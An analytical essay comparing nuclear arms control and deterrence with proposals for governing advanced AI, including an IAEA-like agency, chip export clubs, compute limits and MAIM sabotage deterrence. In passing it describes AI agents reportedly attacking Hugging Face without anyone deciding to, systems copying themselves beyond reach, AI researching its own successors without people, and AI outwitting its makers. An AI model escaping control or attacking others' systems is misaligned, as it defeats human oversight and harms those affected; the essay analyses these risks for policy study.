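The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Kristensen and Korda put the latest increase at roughly 130, though part of it comes from a new estimate of Russia's existing stockpile. They expect that new warheads may soon outnumber those the two countries dismantle each year.

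China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It added about 20 warheads in 2025, and the American defence department believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. It already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. It seems to be expanding partly to secure its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Even if China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as either the United States or Russia.

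Governments are also reversing some Cold War reductions and disclosing less about their arsenals. The United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its ships and submarines, contrary to a pledge it made in 1992. Russia says it has placed nuclear weapons in Belarus. Britain and France no longer publish how many warheads they have. Without New START's declarations, outsiders have to estimate American and Russian deployments from less reliable evidence.

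### AI and nuclear forces

AI could weaken deterrence by making second-strike forces easier to find or disable. Software that combined sonar, satellite and other data might locate missile submarines, and a cyber attack might block their launch orders. A government that feared this might fire early in a crisis. No country has publicly demonstrated such a capability, and Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in nuclear command systems mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring. Its role may be growing. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) notes that the head of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to their mission. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time for decisions and that leaders under stress tend to trust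 a machine's analysis over their own judgement, a mistake Petrov avoided in 1983. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers have no common definition of such control and no way to enforce it. Human control of launches would also not protect submarines from an enemy that used AI to find them. Negotiators dropped the subject of human control from the NPT conference's draft.

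### Institutions and non-use

The institutions of nuclear restraint have eroded. For the first time since the 1970s, no agreement limits the American and Russian arsenals, and the inspections that went with the limits have ended too. There are still nine nuclear states, and the NPT, its inspectors and the informal halt to explosive tests have survived, though all three are weaker than in 2021.

Restraint in using nuclear weapons has held better. Russia accepted humiliating defeats in 2022 without using one, India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days, and the United States attacked Iran with conventional bombs. But leaders now make nuclear threats more openly, and Putin's threats seem to have made the United States somewhat more cautious. If other leaders copy him, they may have to choose in a later crisis between carrying out a threat and losing credibility.

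The absence of nuclear use since 2022 is weak evidence that the danger has stayed low. Even if the annual risk had risen to 5 per cent in 2022, the chance of five years without nuclear use would have been about 77 per cent. Woodward's account of autumn 2022 suggests that officials thought the risk was even higher for a time.

On this evidence, the institutions have suffered serious damage and the beliefs behind non-use are under some strain, but no state has used a nuclear weapon. Non-use can survive without arms treaties, since it lasted 18 years before the first one, but those years included the Cuban missile crisis.

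## 2017 to 2026: proposals to copy nuclear institutions for AI

While governments were letting nuclear agreements lapse, people worried about AI were proposing to copy them. In a 2017 Harvard study, Allen and Chan asked what the American government could learn from how it had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

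The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, so he advises AI developers not to put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that sharing complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. Other researchers draw on the rules for nuclear power stations. They want AI developers to show in advance that a system's risks are below a set limit, and they suggest borrowing from nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance.

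Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations about AI. The review therefore shows how researchers use the comparison, but not how often it is useful.

### An agency with inspectors

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as an example to follow, according to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which rejects the idea.

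Under the OpenAI proposal, the agency would track compute and energy use and supervise any project above a threshold of capability or resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their models. Companies would first adopt parts of the system voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

The proposal offered little in return for oversight. IAEA members can get help with peaceful nuclear technology, but OpenAI's leaders promised only that developers below the threshold could work without licences or audits. They thought the AI systems of 2023 carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would not have regulated OpenAI's existing products. A threshold may still be sensible, but a company has an interest in where it is set.

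Miotti's consortium would have a monopoly on the most advanced research, much like the authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal committee proposed in 1946. OpenAI's agency would inspect work that companies continued to own. Companies and governments would find inspection easier to accept, but the inspectors would face the difficulty that led the 1946 committee to prefer ownership to inspection.

### A bargain over chips

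*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) models a different proposal on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which led to a system that let countries get nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, wants the United States and its democratic allies to form a club whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undermining the rules.

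Governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing, since they are the most likely to be building frontier systems, and would test models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. The agreement would not cover models without such capabilities. O'Keefe doubts that countries would let an international body regulate their companies directly, so each country would write the common standards into its own law. Experts from a central organisation would check on the members, members would check on each other, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services.

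Poorer members could choose among cheap access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software. This threat is credible because chip production is concentrated. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could make the machines that print their finest patterns.

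The benefits would have to attract members without helping them cheat. If the club gave a country chips and model weights, the country could leave and keep them, much as North Korea left the NPT with the knowledge and material it had gained. Access to a model that runs abroad is safer for the club because the club can withdraw it, but that also makes it less valuable to the country receiving it.

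Other researchers have adapted the NPT more directly. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind proposed that only countries with good enough domestic regulation should have powerful chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, suggested an "NPT+" that would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits.

### Compute as the counterpart of fissile material

Both the agency and the club depend on counting chips. In a 2024 study that Hatz summarises, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control computing hardware far more easily than data or algorithms, because it is physical and comes from few suppliers. The number of chips also limits how much training a developer can do. The total number of calculations in a training run is

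C = n × s × u × t,

where n is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each, u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t is the time the run lasts.

Suppose a treaty allowed at most 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip could perform 10¹⁵ a second but averaged 40 per cent of that in use. A developer with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit, and one with 100,000 chips would need about 29. An agency that knew how many chips a developer had could therefore estimate the earliest date at which the developer could exceed the limit, but it would still have to find out whether the developer was trying to.

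A fixed compute limit would also weaken over time. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb changes little, but better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If their efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the limit and train a system that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies.

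The United States came close to a global system of this kind in January 2025. President Biden's "AI diffusion rule" covered the export of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it divided the world into three groups, and a few close allies would have faced almost no restrictions. American officials would have checked compliance, and other countries would have received chips in return for accepting the conditions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The National Institute for Public Policy quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation."

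The administration has since organised Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains for AI. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* reports that Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. The coalition's membership and control over supplies resemble those of the club that O'Keefe described, but it aims to secure production rather than enforce safety rules.

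### Why the NPT became possible

In a 2025 RAND study, which Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues ask why the superpowers agreed on non-proliferation in 1968 after failing to agree on international control in 1946. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. Boudreaux expects no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and how restraint would benefit them.

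The dates fit this explanation, but it rests on a single success. Mutual vulnerability also cannot have been enough by itself, because countries without the bomb had to sign the treaty too, and many of them did so under the protection of a nuclear ally. The Quincy Institute likewise treats non-proliferation as cooperation between the superpowers, and thinks competition among three of them is now helping to destroy it.

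If the RAND study is right, Chips for Peace has a serious weakness. The club's power over other countries comes from American and allied control of the chip supply, so China would probably see the proposal as another attempt to lock in an American lead. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join, and he notes that it is trying to build its own chip industry. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate international body for AI.

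Boudreaux's condition could also be met without weapons. If the American and Chinese governments both came to believe that they could lose control of their own most advanced systems, each would be vulnerable to an accident in the other's laboratory, and they would share an interest in restraint even while one was ahead. But their leaders would first need to believe in the danger, whereas by the 1960s American and Soviet leaders did not doubt what a hydrogen bomb would do.

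### Objections to the nuclear model

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers points out, so restricting nuclear technology leaves most of the economy unaffected. AI has uses in nearly every industry. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that a civilian nuclear programme can do without the steps that produce bomb material, but AI has no similar division. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

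Supporters of controls reply that they want to restrict only the most capable systems. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that nuclear-style institutions may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to build, and depends on physical assets that officials can monitor. For AI with minimal risks, he thinks the lighter governance of the internet may be a better model. This distinction answers the complaint that nuclear rules would hold back ordinary software, but the most dangerous systems may also be the most useful. AI Frontiers notes that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while each improvement in AI brings a further advantage. A country that stopped improving its AI at some threshold would therefore fall further behind each year unless its rivals stopped too.

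AI models are harder to keep from spreading than nuclear technology. To give another country its nuclear programme, a country would have to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists, and intelligence agencies would probably notice. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them over a network. Klyman and Piliero say that very little can prevent a model's spread once its developer releases it openly, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. In 2024, many models only one generation behind the best were free to download.

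The usual reply is that governments should act before a model exists. A developer still needs a large number of chips to train a new frontier system, and governments could require strict security for the finished weights. Chips also become outdated within a few years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for decades, so a country cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind technologically. But smugglers have already taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to learn to make comparable ones. It concludes that export controls can only gain time. That is fair, although a few years could be valuable if governments and researchers used them to make AI safer.

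Klyman and Piliero prefer limiting how countries use AI to limiting the AI they possess. They cite the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber attacks, and an American-Soviet agreement that restrained dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting either country's ships. A similar agreement could require governments to report dangerous AI incidents or announce large training runs. Such rules are suited to preventing misuse by governments. They would do less to prevent loss of control, because a government cannot guarantee the behaviour of a system it does not control.

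In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Rebecca Gibbons worries about the leading role of private companies in AI. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that could affect millions of people, but they answer to investors. The armed forces try to keep every nuclear weapon under their own control, while AI companies make money by distributing their products quickly and widely.

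O'Keefe draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He thinks an international agreement would probably work best if private companies did most of the development, because governments regulate companies more readily than they regulate themselves. Governments can supervise dangerous industries closely, as they do with nuclear power and aviation. They could also accept international responsibility for what their companies do, as they did for space activities under the Outer Space Treaty.

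O'Keefe's reply holds only if governments want the companies to be careful. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost a contract with the American defence department after objecting to uses of its models connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts found unlawful. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and this episode supports their argument.

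Critics also say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but do not agree about the danger of AI. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026 that the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian, argues that AI has not had a moment when fear turned into political action. At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, American Vice-President J. D. Vance told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety.

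The critics are right about AI but exaggerate how much people agreed in 1945. The American public was divided over international control, and the superpowers took 18 years to reach their first agreements. Countries also do not need identical fears to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union had different reasons for wanting fewer nuclear states. Still, this history is little comfort to anyone who thinks AI must be brought under control within a few years. The *Foreign Affairs* essay itself says the world cannot wait for an equivalent of Hiroshima.

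The same essay argues that nuclear control is a less successful model than its admirers suppose. Superpower pressure and cost often limited the spread of nuclear weapons more than institutions did, but neither stopped the most determined governments. China and France, two of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, did not join the treaty until 1992.

An incomplete success is arguably still worth copying, since nine nuclear states are less dangerous than thirty. Whether this holds for AI depends on how many failures the world could survive. If 20 developers could each build a forbidden system, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of evading the controls, the chance that none succeeded would be about 36 per cent. A non-proliferation treaty with one or two violators could count as a success, and so could a similar record for controls on AI that criminals might misuse. But if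 Yudkowsky is right that a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be fatal, the same record would be a complete failure for controls on superintelligence.

### What the differences can teach

Hatz replies to all these objections that the two technologies need not be alike for the comparison to be useful. Nuclear history gives researchers precise terms for describing rivalry, and the proposals of 1946 make ambitious ideas about AI easier to discuss. It also shows which methods are unlikely to work. If researchers find that an IAEA for AI would fail because software is harder to track than uranium, they have still learned something from the comparison. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* similarly argues that nuclear concepts can contribute to AI safety if policymakers apply them broadly.

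This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, since differences between the two cases can be instructive, but it gives little reason to hope that AI will follow the same course. The success of nuclear restraint makes restraint in AI more likely only if the two cases are similar in the ways that made nuclear restraint succeed.

### An enrichment plant and a data centre

The differences are clearest in the work an inspector would have to do. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the fissile form. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90. An enrichment plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Every kilogram of uranium-235 that enters the plant has to end up somewhere, so

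F × f = P × p + W × w,

where F, P and W are the weights of the uranium that enters, the enriched product and the depleted remainder, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in each.

For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant makes 11.1 tonnes of fuel at 4 per cent, the fuel contains about 444 kilograms. The remaining 88.9 tonnes, at 0.3 per cent, contain the other 267 kilograms. If inspectors found only 640 kilograms, the operator would have to explain where the rest had gone. Measurement errors can hide small losses in a large plant, but inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of highly enriched uranium.

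Computation leaves no such balance for inspectors to check. They could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but they could not tell from those figures whether the chips had been used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

| | Enrichment plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Uranium entering and leaving | Chips and electricity |
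| Physical sign of a violation | Missing uranium, or enrichment far above what reactors need | None that clearly separates forbidden training from permitted work |
| What a violator can take away | Heavy, traceable material | Files that can be copied over a network |
| Other users of the site | Few, mainly makers of reactor fuel | Possibly thousands of businesses |
| Secrets at risk in an inspection | Centrifuge designs | Model weights, algorithms and customers' data |

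A hidden data centre would also be hard to detect from its chips, because they give off no radiation. A very large one would be difficult to conceal because it needs so much power and cooling, but a developer might spread the work over several smaller sites.

Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He studied the verification of nuclear agreements and concluded that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than problems inspectors have already solved, if they concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods and institutions in advance. Engineers have suggested building devices into chips that would confirm how someone had used the chips, without revealing everything about the work, or stop the chips from running outside an approved setting. O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows whether such devices would withstand a determined government.

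Another essay in AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could do without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This is probably the quickest way to get reliable information and the hardest politically. Auditors with that much access could learn how a rival's best systems worked, just as inspectors in the Soviet Union could have located targets in 1946. Daley (2026) therefore begins his warnings about AI in *Proving the Negative* with the test-ban talks of early 1963, which had stalled over inspections.

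*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends starting the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange among verification experts. The nuclear precedent is mixed. The scientists who designed the monitoring network of 1958 gave diplomats a specific system to negotiate over, but could not settle how many inspectors Khrushchev would accept.

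## 2025 to 2026: deterrence as a model for AI, and the problem of speed

An inspection agreement on AI would require rivals to show one another valuable secrets. Deterrence restrained the nuclear superpowers before they signed any agreement, so some writers hope it can do the same for AI. The best-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

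### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps even weapons that would disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. No rival could rely on a promise never to use it. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect powerful states to disable a threatening project before it succeeds, and think a state that foresees this will be reluctant to start one.

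They do not want states to attack AI development in general. The clearest trigger they give is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, describe a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on their own. A state that discovered such a project could escalate in steps:

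1. Its spies would watch the rival's laboratories and data centres.
2. Its hackers, or insiders it had recruited, would secretly spoil a training run so that the finished model performed badly.
3. It would openly use cyber attacks to disable cooling systems or nearby power stations.
4. It would destroy data centres with missiles or other physical attacks.
5. As a last resort, it would threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

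*Superintelligence Strategy* expects this to be stable because frontier AI projects are hard to protect. A project needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this would take resources that its developers need to stay ahead. Governments could make the arrangement safer by telling each other what they would attack, allowing verification, and building data centres far from cities. They would deliberately leave the data centres vulnerable, much as the superpowers limited their missile defences in the ABM Treaty.

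A nuclear power threatens to punish an attacker, but a state that practised MAIM would threaten to make a rival's project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is apt but not very encouraging, because the first American strikes did not prevent a second war, and Iran, unlike China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

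Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, doubt that the threat would deter a determined state. If the state gives up its project, it loses the project, and if it suffers sabotage, it loses the project too. David Abecassis makes a similar objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To put their point in symbols, let V be the value of winning the race, s the probability that sabotage succeeds, and K whatever the state loses through sabotage beyond what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. Racing pays as long as

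(1 − s) × V > s × K.

If K is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If K is as large as V, sabotage needs to succeed only about half the time to deter racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that K would be substantial, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and ignoring repeated warnings would reveal hostile intentions and invite harsher measures. They add that MAIM could still slow such a state and push it towards less risky methods. This is a reasonable answer, but to make K large, the other states must threaten something close to war, and the racing state may not believe them.

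### The nuclear conditions, tested on AI

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on several conditions:

- Each side knows who its adversary is.
- A victim can tell who attacked it.
- The victim's means of retaliation survive the attack.
- Both sides can see when someone crosses the threshold.
- Both understand the damage in advance.
- The people who make the decision fear that damage.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney test AI against a similar list of seven conditions. They judge that it fails four and leave the other three in doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics should not judge a threat of sabotage by the standards of retaliation, and point out that mutual assured destruction worked even though reality often fell short of the theory. Their objection is right about some of the conditions but not all.

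There is little doubt about where an attacking missile came from, but a hacker using advanced AI could imitate another country's methods. Wildeford and Delaney also imagine a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator, which would leave the victim with nobody to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. That is true of a developer's decision to start a project, since a ruined training run is useless whoever ruined it. But a government whose project had failed would still look for a culprit, and it might strike back at the wrong country or mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack. MAIM is also designed for states with large data centres to lose, but the adversary may be a private company or a criminal group with a copied model.

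Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the saboteur acts before anyone has attacked it. But the victim can retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyber attack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar warnings by American generals to show that vague threats can work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyber attack. This example undermines their case, because if fear of nuclear retaliation protects the grid, it probably also protects the power stations and data centres that a saboteur would have to attack. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, proposed nearly the reverse of MAIM, in which rival AI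 powers would threaten to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure.

States may be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons even after superintelligence is developed. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI could help states find enemy submarines, but it could also help them hide their own, for instance with underwater drones that imitate submarines. If enough nuclear weapons remained safe from attack, no lead in AI would be fully decisive, and a rival would have less reason to risk war to prevent one.

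### Seeing the threshold

The Soviet Union kept its first atomic test secret in 1949, but American and British weather aircraft collected some of the radioactive debris on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials did not believe their country's monopoly had ended until they saw further intelligence. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters when someone first deploys a superintelligence, and people might take time to recognise it even after it exists.

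The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 supports this view. The model had cost much less to build than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who concentrate on compute, chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms, model design and the efficient use of data, which may matter as much.

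He describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack it. Or it might overlook a real project and find itself dominated. An alarm is more likely to be false when the event it warns of is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one large AI project in a hundred is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence services recognise 90 per cent of real bids but wrongly suspect 5 per cent of harmless projects. Among 10,000 projects, they would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 85 per cent of their alarms would be wrong. Intelligence that looks accurate can therefore still be a poor reason to attack.

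Each side would also know that the other was worried about missing a real bid. Arnold describes how this could spiral, with each government expecting to be attacked as soon as it seems close to success and therefore considering attacking first. Spying might make this worse, because an agent who can see a rival's progress can often steal the method too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that governments can start with a rough line for deterrence instead of an exact one, clarify it through talks, and use minor sabotage to show when a rival has gone too far. Their first point is persuasive, since a frightened government might attack under any doctrine. But a government that had publicly promised to sabotage a recursion would lose credibility by waiting for better evidence,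 so the promise could add to the pressure to act.

The start of a recursion is also harder to identify than a nuclear explosion. AI's share of research can grow a little each month, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival could say which increase was too much. Kluth writes that the industry has entered a phase of "recursive self-improvement", while Hendrycks and Khoja reserve the word "recursion" for research that AI systems do entirely by themselves. Unless governments settle on one definition, they could disagree about whether a company has started a recursion.

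They also disagree about the damage. The Modern War Institute essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that countries have taken years or decades to absorb widely useful technologies such as electricity, so even a very powerful AI system might not change the balance of power overnight. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* treats AI risk as more like nuclear winter, with its uncertain chain of effects on global systems, than like the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a government would have to risk war to prevent something it knew only from forecasts. Wildeford and Delaney add that most people still see training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what is at stake. Mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930, but officials came to accept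 it only after they had seen nuclear weapons used.

### Accidents and systems beyond control

Deterrence works on someone who weighs the harm from retaliation against the gain from attacking, and nobody makes that comparison before an accident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody at the company had decided to attack, so there was no decision that a threat of retaliation against OpenAI could have changed.

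Threats are even less useful against a system that its makers do not control. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nuclear security ultimately depends on controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety also requires controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers. Stalin and Truman both had cities they did not want to lose, whereas an AI system might have nothing that a government could threaten. Kluth adds that AI does not intrinsically share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

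MAIM could help a little here because it depends on stopping a project as well as deterring its owners. If a government discovered that a rival was about to lose control of a recursion, it could cut the power to the data centre, whatever the rival's intentions. The threat of sabotage would also give developers a reason to avoid the riskiest kinds of research. But sabotage would come too late if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

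Sabotage might even cause the accident, because a hacker who corrupted an AI system's training data to make it less capable could also damage the training that kept it obedient. The Modern War Institute essay raises this danger for AI connected to nuclear forces, and suggests that nuclear powers might agree to ban some kinds of interference.

Other writers would rather not rely on sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, because rivals cannot stop a project that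 can withstand attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that MAIM would become unstable if AI projects could resist cyber attacks. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would reduce the danger of a surprise attack but do little about loss of control, since every country could keep developing AI at full speed.

### Cooperation in a repeated game

If states cannot be sure of stopping one another, they might still hold back because each expects the other to respond in kind. Game theorists study this situation with the prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back, and the table shows what one of them gains. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

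| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | R = 3 | 0 |
| Race | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a similar table to set out the view of people who favour racing, and they caution that the order of the outcomes matters more than the exact figures.

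If the rivals meet again and again, each can hold back until the other races and then race for ever after. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the player is impatient or expects the game to end soon. A player who always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R / (1 − w) in total. A player who races gets T once and P from then on. Holding back is at least as good if

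R / (1 − w) ≥ T + w × P / (1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers in the table, w must be at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. If T is raised to 20 to represent a decisive lead in AI, the threshold becomes 17/19, or about 0.89. If w stood only for the chance of another round, the players would need to expect about two rounds in the first case and nine or ten in the second.

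Poor observation makes cooperation harder still. If a rival needs k rounds to notice that someone is racing, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition becomes

wᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

| Gain from racing alone (T) | Weight needed if the rival notices after one round | Weight needed if the rival notices after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The problem that Arnold describes in AI Frontiers therefore affects voluntary cooperation as much as sabotage. Verification that shortened the delay would help both.

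Even a threshold of 0.89 may be too optimistic, because it applies only if the loser can still punish the winner. A state with a decisive advantage could not be punished in later rounds and would keep its gain permanently, so holding back would not be the better choice however much it valued future rounds.

The risk of losing control works in the other direction. Suppose that a state that raced alone would gain 20 if it succeeded but had a probability c of losing control of its AI, at a cost of 100 to itself. Its expected gain would be

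(1 − c) × 20 − c × 100 = 20 − 120c.

Once c is above about 14 per cent, this is less than the 3 it would get by holding back, so racing would be a mistake even with no fear of punishment. A government that puts c at 1 per cent would therefore behave differently from one that puts it at 20 per cent, even if they agreed about everything else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue similarly that racing is in nobody's interest. They think its supporters underestimate the danger and overestimate the prize.

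Hatz also reviews a study by Stafford and colleagues, who use a model that combines arms races with commercial innovation races. They find that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that spending on safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

### Kluth's case for the game of Chicken

Kluth thinks the prisoner's dilemma may be too optimistic a model for AI. Players who repeat the game can reach a stable arrangement, as he says the superpowers did, but he sees nothing stable about a technology that has advanced so much within a few months. He prefers Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. If one swerves, the other wins, and if neither swerves, both crash. The crash is the worst outcome for both drivers, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each player's worst outcome is to hold back while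 the other does not.

He takes the idea from Schelling, who imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because both would burn. But each can act provocatively, raising the risk of an accident, in the hope that the other will give way first. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Kluth adds that AI agents are like matches that can spark on their own and build new matches.

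In this game, a larger prize makes crashes more likely. Suppose the illustrative values of T and R stay at 5 and 3, a driver who swerves alone gets 0, and the payoff when neither swerves falls from 1 to −100. In one standard solution, both drivers choose at random, and each goes straight just often enough that the other does equally well by swerving or going straight. Each then goes straight about 2 per cent of the time, and they crash about once in 2,600 games. If T rises to 20, each goes straight about 15 per cent of the time, and they crash about once in 47 games. Real governments do not choose at random, but a larger prize would tempt them to take greater risks too.

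Chicken also rewards a player who appears unable to swerve. Nixon tried to exploit this with his Madman Theory, without much success. A government that seemed certain never to slow its AI companies might persuade its rival to slow down, but if both governments tried it, neither would slow down, which is the worst outcome for both.

Kluth contrasts the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken too sharply, since Schelling's gasoline room described the Cold War and the Cuban crisis looked much like Chicken. Which game fits AI depends partly on what leaders believe. President Trump, whom Kluth quotes, has said that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that he fears losing the race more than the dangers of racing. If the danger of losing control is high, the two governments may be in a game of Chicken while acting as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither would see a reason to back down.

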